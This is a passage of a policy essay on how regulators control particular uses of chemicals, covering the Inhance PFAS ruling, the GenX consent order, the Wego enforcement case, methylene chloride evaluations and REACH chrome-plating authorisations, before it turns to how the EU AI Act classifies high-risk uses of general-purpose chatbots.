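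This is a strong argument against fining Inhance for what it did before March 2022. It is less clear why the argument should block the orders, which applied only to future production and came 21 months after the company had learned of the problem. By the time the warning came, however, Inhance could no longer report the process as an ongoing use. EPA could have fixed this by accepting a late report, but its own policy would then have required it to exempt the process.

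The best case for EPA's reading is practical. Companies usually know far more about their own factories than EPA does, and if an unreported use is exempt from a SNUR, they have less reason to report it or even to test for it. Beveridge & Diamond observe that industry used to bear much of the burden of making sure EPA knew about ongoing uses, and that the decision shifts this burden in at least some cases. A company that knew what it was making and kept quiet could not rely on the argument about fair notice, but the court's definition of "new" would still protect it, because a use that is already occurring is not new even if the company concealed it.

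This was the first court decision on how far EPA's power to write SNURs extends, but the decision has limited authority as precedent. One of the three judges agreed with the result but did not join the opinion. The court also left open whether the PFAS were exempt as impurities, a narrower ground on which Inhance might have won without any ruling on the meaning of "new".

### Why nobody reported the use

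The PFOA formed when fluorine reacted with the plastic. Inhance did not buy it, add it to anything or sell it as a product, so the company's purchasing records would have shown only plastic and gas. Finding the PFAS required testing a container or its contents, which apparently nobody did until the summer of 2020. EPA's report of March 2021 called the reaction that forms PFAS "anticipated", which suggests that a chemist could have predicted it, though EPA wrote this after it had found them.

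The accounts disagree about when EPA found out. Wilson says neither EPA nor the company knew until March 2022, while Beveridge & Diamond say EPA learned in late 2021. The complaint quotes EPA press releases from January and March 2021 about PFAS from fluorinated containers, so EPA must have known of the general problem by then. All of these dates fall after July 2020, when it was already too late to report an ongoing use. The earlier date matters mainly for judging EPA's speed, because it means more than a year passed between the agency's own tests and its notice to Inhance.

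The SNUR would not have worked even if Inhance had tested a container in 2015 and told EPA at once. The process was already 32 years old by then, and a requirement to give notice before starting could not have prevented the exposure it had already caused. EPA would have exempted the process as an ongoing use, and Inhance could have gone on making PFAS until EPA finished a rule under section 6. The same would apply to an AI use that became common before a regulator had named it.

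### After the ruling

The court stressed that EPA could still regulate the process under section 6, and even Inhance agreed. On 11 April 2024, three weeks after the decision, the two groups and others petitioned EPA for a section 6 rule against the three PFAS the agency had judged most dangerous. EPA granted the petition on 10 July and promised to begin a proceeding "promptly". On 30 September it asked the public for information about the risks, the uses of fluorinated containers, and possible alternatives and restrictions. *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Zeldin* (Edwards, 2026), an appeals court opinion from May 2026, mentions no later step towards a rule.

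The Pennsylvania case ended without a judgment on whether Inhance had broken the law. The two groups had also sued the company, but a federal court in Washington dismissed their suit on 6 April 2023, as Bloomberg Law's *Plastics Company Wins Dismissal of Groups’ PFAS Production Case* (2023) reports. The court reasoned that EPA was already "diligently prosecuting" the matter, but it allowed the groups to sue again if EPA failed to follow through. They then joined the government's case in Pennsylvania.

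According to E&E News' *EPA ditches ‘forever chemicals’ suit*, the government voluntarily dropped that case after the Fifth Circuit's ruling. Bob Sussman, a former EPA deputy administrator who represents the groups, pointed out that the Pennsylvania court did not have to follow the Fifth Circuit. By withdrawing, the government gave up the chance for a second court to interpret "new".

The groups sued EPA itself on 25 July 2024. They relied on section 4(f) of TSCA, which gives the agency 180 days to start acting once it has information that a chemical may pose a significant risk of serious or widespread harm. They argued that EPA had such information by 29 March 2023, when it proposed drinking-water limits and declared that no dose of PFOA was safe. If so, the deadline passed that September.

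In December 2024 a district court dismissed the case. It held that EPA had done enough by asking for comments, because gathering information is the first step in making any rule. This sets a low standard, since a request for comments restricts nothing and section 4(f) calls for action "to prevent or reduce" the risk. The groups also argued that section 7 required EPA to go to court over an imminent hazard. The judge doubted that this duty existed and held that, if it did, it would arise only after EPA proposed a section 6 rule without making it effective immediately. EPA had not proposed one, so by that reasoning its delay kept the duty from arising.

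The appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the dismissal on 1 May 2026, but for a different reason. Edwards concluded that neither group had standing, meaning the right to bring the case. An organisation can sue on behalf of its members, but these two conceded that they were not traditional membership organisations, and the court refused to treat their employees as the equivalent of members. It also declined to consider statements about standing that the groups first submitted on appeal. The court did not decide whether a request for comments satisfies the 180-day deadline, so another plaintiff could raise that question.

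According to PEER's *EPA Retracts Central Claim of PFAS Progress* (2026), fluorinated containers with PFAS in their walls were still in use in September 2026, and EPA was opposing the groups' efforts to stop their manufacture. If Inhance kept treating 200 million containers and other items a year, it treated about 1.2 billion in the six years after EPA first heard about the mosquito spray. EPA continued to state on its websites that companies no longer made PFOA in the United States or imported it. PEER filed a formal complaint about this in October 2025, and EPA agreed to correct the pages nearly eleven months later.

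## GenX: use conditions that went unchecked

EPA missed Inhance's process because nobody had reported it. The manufacturer of GenX, another kind of PFAS, did notify EPA, and the agency set conditions before it allowed production. But EPA did not inspect the factory for compliance with those conditions until eight years later.

### The 2009 order

On 30 June 2008 the chemical company DuPont sent EPA premanufacture notices for an acid and its ammonium salt, both known as GenX. EPA found that it had too little information to judge their effects, that they might present an unreasonable risk if uncontrolled, and that large quantities would probably reach the environment. It signed a consent order with DuPont in 2009. In 2015 DuPont spun off part of its business as Chemours, which took over the order and the Fayetteville Works, a factory beside the Cape Fear River in North Carolina.

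*EPA Toxic Substances Control Act Consent Orders Need Better Coordination* (2020), a report by the agency's independent auditors, the Office of Inspector General, describes the order's terms. DuPont had to give workers respiratory and skin protection, test the substances for harm to health and the environment, and send EPA the test plans and results. It also had to destroy or recycle 99 per cent of the GenX in its waste water and air emissions, by whatever method it chose.

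EPA staff told the auditors that 99 per cent was strict but achievable. They also said that orders more commonly forbid all releases or set a numerical limit. A percentage is harder to check, because an inspector must find out how much GenX entered the waste streams as well as how much escaped. The permitted release also grows with the amount of waste, so a one per cent allowance rises from 10 kilograms on 1,000 kilograms to a tonne on 100,000 kilograms.

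By-products make checking harder still. EPA's regulations define a by-product as a substance a company produces "without a separate commercial intent" while making or using something else. One production line might make a chemical for sale while another creates the same chemical by accident, and nobody could tell from a sample of river water which line it came from. If a consent order exempted by-products that go to waste, as SNURs do, a factory could meet the 99 per cent target on its main line and still pollute the river from another. The auditors did not discuss by-products, so their report does not establish how much of the GenX in the Cape Fear River the order could have prevented.

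### Eight years of paperwork

The auditors reviewed the order and inspection records and interviewed staff in EPA's chemicals office, its enforcement office and Region 4, the regional office that covers North Carolina. They found that until June 2017 EPA had checked compliance only by reviewing what the manufacturer sent in, so apparently nobody at EPA had checked the capture rate at the factory. The chemicals office kept a spreadsheet of the required tests and knew of no problems with them.

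In June 2017 local media reported that GenX was in the Cape Fear River. EPA headquarters then asked Region 4 to inspect the Fayetteville Works, and inspectors visited on 28 and 29 June. This was EPA's first TSCA inspection there. The regional staff had not known the order existed and had to ask for a copy. The enforcement office, which is responsible for inspections, had not reviewed the order before EPA signed it.

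EPA sent Chemours a notice of violation in February 2019, but the notice did not allege any breach of the 2009 order at Fayetteville. Perhaps the factory was meeting the 99 per cent target, and the remaining one per cent was enough to contaminate the river. Or the GenX may have come from a process the order did not cover, or EPA may not yet have had the evidence to prove a breach. An earlier inspection would have helped to show which explanation was right, but it might not have kept GenX out of the river.

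The auditors recommended that the enforcement office approve the terms of any order its inspectors would have to check. EPA offered instead to consult that office and said it expected the two offices to agree. The auditors rejected this as too weak, and the recommendation was still unresolved when they published their report in May 2020. They also recommended that EPA send each final order to the region concerned and confirm that it had arrived. EPA instead promised a searchable database of orders by the end of 2020, which the auditors accepted, though a database is less useful to an inspector who has no reason to search it.

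### The Chemours settlement

The PFAS case that Beveridge & Diamond described as tentatively settled in June 2026 was against Chemours. EPA's *Chemours Settlement Summary* (2026) puts its total value at more than $450 million. This includes a $22.5 million penalty, which EPA based on what the company could afford, and a $90 million programme to reduce PFAS discharges. Most of the allegations concern water pollution and hazardous waste, but EPA also alleges three violations of TSCA:

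- Chemours left relevant information out of a premanufacture notice.
- It broke the record-keeping terms of a section 5(e) order.
- It made and processed PFAS outside an enclosed process.

The allegation about records matters because EPA had relied on the manufacturer's own information for so long. If a company doesn't keep the records an order requires, even a check on paper becomes unreliable. The last allegation appears to rest on a 1987 SNUR for HFPO, a chemical used to make other fluorinated substances. That rule requires notice before any new use other than making such substances in an enclosed process. EPA's *Complaint* (2026) also cites a SNUR on a second chemical, which requires notice before a factory makes, imports or processes 10,000 pounds or more of it in a year.

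The government asked for fines only under the water and waste laws, and under TSCA it asked the court to order Chemours to comply. The settlement was tentative because the public could comment on it until 29 July and a judge then had to approve it. Chemours (2026) told investors that it was not admitting liability. North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, complained that the deal "does practically nothing to clean up our water" (Fortune, 2026). Chemours did agree to add pollution controls at its North Carolina factory, but which ones will depend on what an outside engineering firm recommends.

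### Too few inspectors

The EPA Office of Inspector General had warned about weak oversight seven years before the Fayetteville inspection, in *EPA Needs a Coordinated Plan to Oversee Its Toxic Substances Control Act* (2010). Its auditors spent a year interviewing EPA staff and outside experts and analysing the agency's procedures and data. By September 2008, EPA had restricted 1,432 chemicals through consent orders and issued 1,415 SNURs. Yet in fiscal year 2008 it carried out 56 inspections under the main part of TSCA, down from 114 three years earlier.

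That part of the Act applied to an estimated hundreds of thousands of companies and sites, though EPA had no complete list of them. At the 2008 rate, inspecting even 100,000 of them once would have taken almost 1,800 years. The Fayetteville Works was in Region 4, which was better covered than most because it was one of only three regions that had taken on these inspections. Each of the three had the equivalent of one full-time inspector.

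Money was one reason for the shortage. An enforcement official told the auditors that TSCA struggled to compete for staff with programmes that could impose $10 million fines. The auditors found that the enforcement office prioritised cases likely to bring the highest fines over those that would reduce the most risk. Inspectors also concentrated on smaller firms because they assumed large companies knew the rules and were more likely to follow them.

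DuPont itself was a counterexample. In 2005 it agreed to pay more than $10 million for failing to tell EPA about a chemical's risks, in violations dating back to 1981. A lawyer working on a class action for residents of Ohio and West Virginia brought the information to EPA in 2001, after the agency's own monitoring had missed the violations.

EPA's measure of success could not have revealed such a failure either. The agency reported to Congress that 100 per cent of the new chemicals that entered the market in fiscal years 2005 and 2006 posed no unreasonable risk. It calculated this figure by checking whether its reviews would have caught the risks that companies disclosed during the year. A company that ran no tests, or kept the results to itself, could not lower the score. About 85 per cent of premanufacture notices contained no toxicity data in the first place.

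EPA agreed with the 2010 recommendations, which included closer cooperation between the chemicals and enforcement offices and a list of manufacturers and importers to help inspectors choose whom to visit. The events at Fayetteville suggest that cooperation was still poor in 2017.

A later audit, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Lacks Complete Guidance for the New Chemicals Program* (2023), followed hotline complaints about EPA's reviews of new chemicals. Of the 52 internal guidance documents the auditors examined, EPA had not reviewed 36 within the past year, as its policy required, and had not finalised 48. The auditors chose the documents by judgement, so these proportions may not hold for the rest of the programme's guidance. The branch that assesses risks estimated it needed 16 more full-time staff. EPA agreed to all four recommendations, which covered guidance, record-keeping,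 computer failures and workload.

The auditors also noted that EPA had completed 3,830 reviews of new chemicals between June 2016 and November 2022 without barring any from the market. EPA's own count of 23 prohibitions and holds covers a longer period and also includes new uses. Since most chemicals now reach the market with conditions, protection depends on whether companies follow them. The 2023 audit did not examine inspections, so it doesn't show whether they had improved.

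### How EPA found Wego's missing notices

In May 2026 EPA filed a complaint against Wego, a group of companies in New York that imports chemicals and sells them to manufacturers. The complaint, *In the Matter of Wego Chemical Group et al* (2026), alleges, among many other things, that Wego should have filed four significant new use notices for a flame retardant. Wego sold four shipments of it, about 79 tonnes in all, to two customers in June and July 2019.

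The alleged new use was importing the flame retardant without a programme of hazard warnings, which the SNUR makes a significant new use regardless of what customers do with the chemical. Containers must carry labels with statements such as "May cause cancer" and "Do not release to water", and the importer must have a safety data sheet with the same warnings. EPA alleges that Wego provided neither and never told its customers in writing about the rule. If it had supplied proper labels and data sheets, it could have imported the chemical without notifying EPA.

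EPA learned of the missing notices because one of its officials e-mailed Wego in May 2021 with questions about the company's compliance with TSCA. The official later requested five years of records naming everyone who had bought the flame retardant. Wego disclosed the four shipments in January 2022, and EPA filed its complaint more than four years later. EPA alleges that, after the official's first e-mail, Wego imported another chemical seven times without the required premanufacture notice.

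EPA also tried to learn about uses through routine reports, which large importers must file every four years. In its reports covering 2016 to 2023, Wego said it did not know, and could not reasonably find out, how its customers used 209 chemicals in one report and 247 in the next. EPA points out that Wego's website lists industries and functions for its products, and alleges that the company already had this information and used it for marketing. EPA would have learned more from a list of likely industries than from Wego's answer, though not what a particular buyer did with the chemicals.

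These are allegations, and Wego had not yet answered them when it obtained a second extension in July 2026. Mondaq (2026) puts the maximum penalty for the whole complaint at about $34 million, most of which would come from the hundreds of alleged reporting failures. The maximum is $49,772 for each missing notice, or about $199,000 for all four.

That penalty is only slightly more than the roughly $45,000 that EPA now estimates a large business spends on filing one notice. A company that expected a one-in-ten chance of being caught would face an average penalty of about $5,000, so on these figures it would save money by not filing. The law allows EPA to count each day of a continuing violation separately, which could make the penalty far larger, but in Wego's case EPA counted each import once.

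### What citizen suits can find

Section 20 of TSCA lets private citizens sue a company to stop a violation, or sue EPA to make it carry out a duty. In 2025, Wego settled a suit of the first kind over unreported imports, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026). The settlement can't have prompted EPA's investigation, which began four years earlier. But it may have influenced Wego, which in June 2025 filed an import report that had been due in January 2021.

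Environmental groups can find unreported imports by reviewing import information and EPA's public database of company reports, according to National Law Review's *EPA, NGOs Continue Aggressive TSCA Enforcement* (2025). They have sued over such imports since 2021 and sometimes ask the court to make a company audit its own records for further violations. EPA itself opened 115 new administrative actions under TSCA in most of 2025, but about 80 per cent concerned lead-based paint.

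The groups' method works less well for new uses. A shipment usually leaves a customs record to compare with a company's reports, but there may be no public record when a factory removes its respirators or releases more of a chemical into its waste water, or when an office gives an AI model a new task. The regulator can't find such uses from the notices it receives, so it needs people to visit sites, test products and rivers, and ask suppliers for their sales records.

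## Methylene chloride and chromium trioxide: judging a substance use by use

When a harmful use is too old for a SNUR, EPA must instead use a formal risk evaluation under section 6 of TSCA. Since 2017 the agency has repeatedly switched between making one finding of risk for the substance, known as the "whole chemical" approach, and making a separate finding for each condition of use. The choice reached a federal appeals court in a case about the solvent methylene chloride. A European dispute over chromium trioxide, which factories use for chrome plating, raised the related question of how narrowly a company must describe a use before anyone can judge it.

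### Fifty-three uses of one solvent

Methylene chloride dissolves paint and evaporates quickly, and its vapour has killed people stripping surfaces in closed rooms. In 1997 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets US workplace limits, cut the permitted average exposure over a working day from 500 parts per million to 25, according to AIHA (2022). OSHA reviewed that standard in 2010 and kept it, citing "ongoing hazards and fatalities".

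EPA began with a 2019 rule that kept methylene chloride paint removers from consumers but did not restrict commercial paint removal. A contractor could still use the product to strip a door, but a homeowner could no longer get it for the same job. An industry group challenged even this limited rule in *Labor Council v. EPA*.

A full evaluation followed in June 2020. Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*, reports that the evaluation covered 53 conditions of use. EPA found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of them and no unreasonable risk in the other six. JD Supra's *EPA Finds Methylene Chloride as a Whole* reports that the evaluation left out exposure through outdoor air, surface water and drinking water.

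In November 2022 EPA replaced these findings with a single finding that methylene chloride as a whole presented an unreasonable risk. It still had to analyse each use separately, because it intended to aim its restrictions at the uses that drove the risk. The single finding also did not add the missing exposures, and EPA looked at air and water in a separate screening exercise.

According to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026), EPA banned 40 of the 53 uses of methylene chloride in May 2024 and allowed the other 13, all commercial or industrial, under strict controls. For those 13, it limited exposure to 2 parts per million averaged over eight hours, less than a tenth of OSHA's limit, and to 16 parts per million over 15 minutes, compared with OSHA's 125.

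The six uses that EPA had cleared in 2020 had therefore lost their clearance. This is hard to attribute to the single finding alone, because EPA had also stopped assuming that workers wear protective equipment. Suppose the air in a workshop contains 25 parts per million and a respirator cuts what the worker breathes to a fiftieth of that. The worker breathes 0.5 parts per million with the respirator, well under EPA's limit, but more than twelve times the limit without it. One reason for the change was that OSHA's standards don't cover every worker, but an assumption like this can decide the result for a use whether EPA makes a single finding or one for each use.

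### EPA's changing rules on evaluation

EPA also has a general rule, known as the framework rule, on how to evaluate chemicals. The first version, from July 2017, provided for a finding on each condition of use. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit struck down a part that had let EPA leave out "legacy" uses, such as asbestos insulation that is no longer sold but is still in buildings.

In 2021 EPA announced that it would make one finding for a whole chemical when most of its uses clearly warranted that. The 2024 framework rule required a single finding every time (Beveridge & Diamond, *EPA Proposes Changes to TSCA Risk Evaluation Framework Rule*). According to AIHA (2024), the rule also required EPA to include every condition of use and every exposure pathway. EPA said it made these changes to follow the statute and court decisions more closely and to apply what it had learned from earlier evaluations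 (Bergeson & Campbell, *EPA Amends Procedural Framework Rule for Conducting TSCA Risk Evaluations*, 2024).

On 23 September 2025, under a new administration, EPA proposed returning to separate findings for each use. It called this the "best reading of the statute" and said it wanted a rule that would not delay evaluations. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) explains that the proposal would also let EPA leave out particular uses, as well as exposures unlikely to result in unreasonable risk. That second change may matter more than the first, because EPA still has to examine 53 uses to make 53 separate findings, but it would not examine the uses it left out.

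EPA first planned to publish the final version in April 2026. Beveridge & Diamond reported that by July, the agency's regulatory agenda had moved the expected date to July. Meanwhile, a challenge to the 2024 rule by the United Steelworkers union and others was on hold in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia.

### The arguments for each approach

Both sides rely on section 6(b)(4)(A) of the Act, which requires EPA to determine whether "a chemical substance presents an unreasonable risk" under "the conditions of use". Supporters of a single finding stress that the determination is about the substance. Their opponents answer that EPA must judge the substance in its uses, and that a risk in one use is no evidence of a risk in another. The wording fits either reading, since EPA could consider the conditions of use together or one at a time.

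In a brief published by the Vermont Attorney General (2025), eleven states, the District of Columbia and New York City defended EPA for treating methylene chloride as a whole. In a parallel brief on the solvent trichloroethylene, published by the California Attorney General, states said that EPA had properly targeted the risk of that substance "as a whole". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* sided with industry against EPA.

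Industry also has a practical complaint. In *EPA Overhauls Rules for Evaluating Existing Chemical Risks*, the law firm Wiley warns that poor communication about a chemical under review can make the chemical lose markets even without a ban. A buyer who reads that a solvent "presents an unreasonable risk" may stop buying it even for use in sealed equipment. EPA (2024) promised to state more clearly which uses contributed significantly to a finding of risk. This would help careful readers, but a retailer's purchasing department might read only the headline.

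Workload is a weaker argument for either side than it looks. EPA was under a court-approved agreement to finish eleven evaluations in 2026. By July, according to Beveridge & Diamond, it had finished one and published complete drafts for only three of the ten due by 31 December. If each of the ten had as many uses as methylene chloride, EPA would have to write and defend 530 separate findings. A single finding per chemical would cut that to ten, but staff would still have to study exposure in each use to decide what to restrict. To reduce the work substantially, EPA would have to leave uses out, and then nobody would know whether those uses are safe.

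The choice also affects what states may do. TSCA generally bars a state from adding new restrictions on a use once EPA has found that the use presents no unreasonable risk. The 2020 findings therefore gave the six cleared uses of methylene chloride some protection from new state laws, and the single finding of 2022 removed that protection. Final EPA restrictions also block new state restrictions on the risks and uses they cover. A manufacturer that sells nationwide therefore has good reason to want separate clearances, while a state that thinks EPA overlooked something has good reason to oppose them, particularly if EPA cleared a use without counting exposure through air or water.

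The best argument for evaluating the whole chemical is that a person can be exposed to it through several uses at once. Suppose it is safe to take in up to 10 units of a substance a day. A furniture restorer breathes in 4 at work, 4 from a product at home, and 4 from the air near a factory. A regulator that evaluated each use separately would clear all three, because none exceeds 10 units, but the restorer would take in 12 a day. In 2024, EPA planned to consider such "real-world exposure scenarios" when it had the information, including exposure to several chemicals at once. The agency said this could matter most in communities with more exposure than the general population.

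But a single finding doesn't require an agency to add up exposures from different uses. The 2022 finding on methylene chloride relied on the 2020 evaluation, which had left out some exposures. An agency that makes separate findings could also count the restorer's 8 units from elsewhere when it judges the use at work. It would then have to decide which of the three uses to cut back, because the restorer's exposure needs to fall by only 2 units and the reduction could come from any of them.

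EPA has sometimes combined exposures. In December 2025 it completed evaluations of five phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, including an analysis of their cumulative risk. It was less thorough with decaBDE, a flame retardant that persists in the environment. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit sent EPA's decaBDE rule back because the agency lacked substantial evidence for leaving the chemical unregulated in sewage sludge, recycled articles, solid waste and waste water. The ruling depended on a special provision for persistent chemicals, which doesn't let EPA exempt an exposure pathway because exposure is low, so its reasoning may not apply to ordinary solvents.

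### What the Fifth Circuit decided in East Fork

Two companies, East Fork Enterprises and Epic Paint, challenged the 2024 methylene chloride rule in the Fifth Circuit, the same court that had ruled for Inhance. The American Chemistry Council also sued. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued separately because it wanted stricter rules.

EPA defended the rule in a written brief in December 2024. On 12 May 2025, it told the court that it was reconsidering two of its positions and would not defend them at oral argument on 3 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025). A litigation summary from the Environmental Law Institute lists the single finding for the whole substance as one of the two.

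On 15 September 2026, the court vacated both the rule and the finding of unreasonable risk behind it, rejected the Sierra Club's petition and returned the matter to EPA. According to Jones, the court held that TSCA requires EPA to evaluate each condition of use and to connect its evidence of unreasonable risk to the particular use it restricts. The court also stressed that the Act allows restrictions only to the extent necessary to eliminate the unreasonable risk. It objected to a near-blanket ban where EPA had not shown that each use needed to be banned.

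EPA's single finding was only one of its errors. The court found no substantial evidence for the assumption that workers go without protective equipment, and it questioned why EPA needed limits so far below OSHA's. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, emphasizes the problems with the evidence most. The court called EPA's risk assessment arbitrary and capricious and inconsistent with the Act's requirement to use the best available science, and it would not let the agency dismiss information in its own record without robust justification. EPA could therefore make 53 separate findings next time and still lose if the data for each were weak.

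The court did not find methylene chloride safe or set an exposure limit, and EPA may still restrict any use for which it can show an unreasonable risk. The court vacated only the action on that solvent, not the 2024 framework rule, although the rule's requirement of a single finding now conflicts with the Fifth Circuit's reading of the Act. Other courts may read the Act differently. A duty to make a finding for each use also does not obviously forbid EPA from counting a person's other exposures in that finding, but EPA would need evidence of those exposures, and the decision makes evidence more expensive to gather.

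Together, the Fifth Circuit's two decisions make it difficult for EPA to regulate old uses. In 2024 the court told the agency to deal with Inhance's process under section 6, and in 2026 it raised the standard of proof for that section. By then, more than six years had passed since EPA first found that 47 uses of methylene chloride were unreasonably risky, and its restrictions on them were no longer in force.

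### How REACH covers customers' uses

Under REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, in force since 2007, suppliers must do much of the work that TSCA assigns to EPA. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). At ten tonnes or more a year, the company must also write a chemical safety report. If the substance is hazardous, the report must cover the uses the company has identified and describe "exposure scenarios", the conditions that keep each use safe, such as ventilation, gloves or a closed machine. The company sends these scenarios to customers with the safety data sheet.

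Suppose a workshop buys a solvent whose exposure scenario covers degreasing metal in a closed machine, but wants to wipe parts by hand instead. Article 37 gives the workshop the right to tell its supplier about this use in writing and ask for it to be covered. The supplier must then assess the use. If it cannot show that hand wiping is safe for people and the environment, it may decline to cover hand wiping, but must give ECHA and the workshop its reasons in writing.

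The workshop can instead buy a closed machine, find a supplier whose scenario covers hand wiping, or stop using the solvent. It can also write its own chemical safety report, which suits a company that doesn't want to reveal its process to a supplier. Article 38 requires a company that does this to send ECHA a short report with a brief description of the use. Under Article 39 it has six months to send that report and twelve months to complete its own assessment, counted from the day the supplier passes on the substance's registration number. A workshop that uses less than a tonne a year may skip the assessment but must still report to ECHA.

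These duties bind the user directly, as Canada's do, unlike those in section 5 of TSCA. But the European workshop does not have to wait for a decision. ECHA learns of the unusual use, while the company that profits from it judges whether it is safe. This requires little effort from regulators, but it works only as well as the workshop's own assessment.

### Authorisation and the chrome platers

REACH is much stricter with a list of especially dangerous substances. After a listed substance's "sunset date", nobody may use it, or supply it for a use, without an authorisation for that use. The applicant describes the use, the exposure it causes and the possible alternatives. Two ECHA committees, one on risk and one on economics, give opinions, and the European Commission decides. For a carcinogen with no known safe dose, the Commission may authorise a use only if the benefits of that use to society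 outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. The Commission sets a date by which the authorisation holder must apply for a review.

Chromium trioxide is such a carcinogen. Platers dissolve it in a bath and pass a current through the liquid to coat parts with chromium metal. The metal on a finished tap or piston rod is harmless, so the danger is mainly to workers who breathe mist from the bath and people who live near the factory. The EU set a sunset date of 21 September 2017, but companies that applied by 21 March 2016 could keep using the substance until the Commission decided on their applications.

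An authorisation also covers the holder's customers if they follow its conditions and notify ECHA. Thousands of small platers therefore did not have to apply themselves if their suppliers did. A group that included the German chemical company Lanxess made one joint application for six uses on behalf of a large part of the industry. One of the six was "functional chrome plating", which includes the plating of aircraft landing gear, hydraulic rods, printing rollers and many other products.

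A description as broad as "functional chrome plating" saves a great deal of paperwork but makes the legal test almost impossible to apply. Another coating might work on a printing roller but fail on landing gear, so there is no single answer to whether a suitable alternative exists. Exposure also varies, because one plater may run an enclosed automatic line while another lowers parts into an open tank by hand. Measurements from a few sites therefore cannot establish what workers breathe at the others.

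The Commission authorised most of the uses on 18 December 2020, more than three years after the sunset date. It tried to narrow them by allowing plating only where the part needed certain properties, such as hardness or resistance to corrosion. That left each plater to judge whether its products qualified. The Commission also required authorisation holders to collect better exposure data for the later review.

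The European Parliament sued, and on 20 April 2023 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the authorisation for functional plating and the other broad surface treatments. The Court held that the Commission had not had enough information to assess the risk and had not properly established that there were no suitable alternatives. It also held that promising to supply data later could not make up for their absence from the application. To avoid forcing platers to close immediately, the Court kept the authorisation in effect for up to a year.

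In East Fork the Fifth Circuit struck down restrictions, and in this judgment the Court of Justice struck down permissions, but both courts refused to let a regulator apply a conclusion to uses it had not examined closely enough. The extra work falls to whoever needs the conclusion. In the US, EPA must collect evidence on each use before it can restrict anything, while in Europe the platers must show that their own use meets the test before they can continue.

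Many platers responded by submitting their own applications. A plater applying for one factory can report what its workers breathe and which coatings its customers have tried and rejected, which gives the committees specific evidence to assess. But every application needs a safety report, a study of alternatives, two opinions and a Commission decision, and neighbouring firms with similar tanks submit much the same material. The number of applications for chromium compounds strained the whole system.

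In September 2023 the Commission asked ECHA to prepare a restriction instead, which is a general rule that applies to everyone without individual applications. ECHA published its proposal in April 2025, covering chromium trioxide and related hexavalent chromium compounds, and opened a six-month public consultation that June. The proposal would ban these compounds except in a few use categories, including plating on metal, plating on plastic and the mixing of plating products. Companies in those categories would have to keep worker exposure and emissions below fixed limits. ECHA's committees were due to give their opinions in 2026, and the restriction would replace authorisation only once the Commission adopted it.

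The proposed categories are about as broad as the uses in the annulled authorisation, but nobody would need to decide whether chromium trioxide has an alternative for plating printing rollers. Platers in every category would instead have to meet numerical limits that an inspector can check by measurement at the factory. The drawback is that a factory could keep plating rollers with a carcinogen, within the limits, even if a good substitute existed.

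Neither system deals well with several sources at once. The risks from a carcinogen with no safe dose roughly add up. If three plating shops in one valley each raise a resident's lifetime risk of cancer by 1 in 100,000, the resident's extra risk is about 3 in 100,000. Each shop's application would weigh only that shop's risk against its benefits, so all three could be correct without accounting for the combined risk. Emission limits for each site would not account for it either. To find the total, a regulator would have to measure the air where the resident lives.

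## The EU AI Act: when a general model enters a high-risk use

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also regulates a technology use by use, but it relies far less on officials than REACH does. REACH requires a chrome plater to get the European Commission's permission to use chromium trioxide, whereas the AI Act will let a company rank job applicants with AI once it has assessed its own system, entered it in an EU database and told the applicants about it.

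### Classification by intended purpose

Apart from a short list of banned practices, the Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product that needs outside certification under certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The employment entry includes systems intended to place targeted job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates.

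The provider largely determines what a system is "intended" for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the intended purpose comes from the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. Two identical programs can therefore fall into different classes if their providers describe them differently.

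A provider may also conclude that a system on the list is not high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk because it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for departures from earlier human decisions, or prepares for an assessment. Software that converts applications into a common format would probably qualify. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Under EU data law, profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's performance at work, so a tool that ranks applicants would almost always be high-risk. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, notes that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even if a human makes the final choice.

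### Why general-purpose models did not fit

In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission assumed that a provider would know what its system was for. The maker of a credit-scoring tool knows this, but the maker of a chatbot does not. If the maker described its chatbot as useful for any office task, regulators could treat it as high-risk for everyone, including people who only used it to write slogans. Or they could ignore it until someone used it for hiring, when the maker might be far away and unaware of that use.

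In 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed requirements for general-purpose models themselves, including rules on risk management, data, accuracy and cybersecurity. Engler objected that a well-designed model could still be inaccurate or biased in a particular application. The requirements would also have applied to models that people used only for trivial tasks, such as recommending clothes.

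The final Act combines the two approaches. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, while providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", have extra ones. These duties apply whether customers use the model to write slogans or to hire staff.

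### One chatbot, two uses

Suppose an advertising agency in Dublin subscribes to a chatbot and uses it to write advertising copy. Annex III does not include copywriting, so the agency has few duties under the Act, such as taking measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The agency then advertises for a designer and receives 200 applications. The office manager pastes them into the chatbot and asks for the best ten. The agency is now using the same software, under the same subscription, for a purpose that Annex III includes.

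AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the rule that decides who is responsible. Under paragraph 1(c), a deployer becomes the provider if it modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk and thereby makes it high-risk. The agency would then have the same duties as a company that makes hiring software, and the chatbot's maker would no longer count as the provider of that particular system. Before it ranked anyone, the agency would have to:

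- set up a process for finding and reducing risks, and a quality management system
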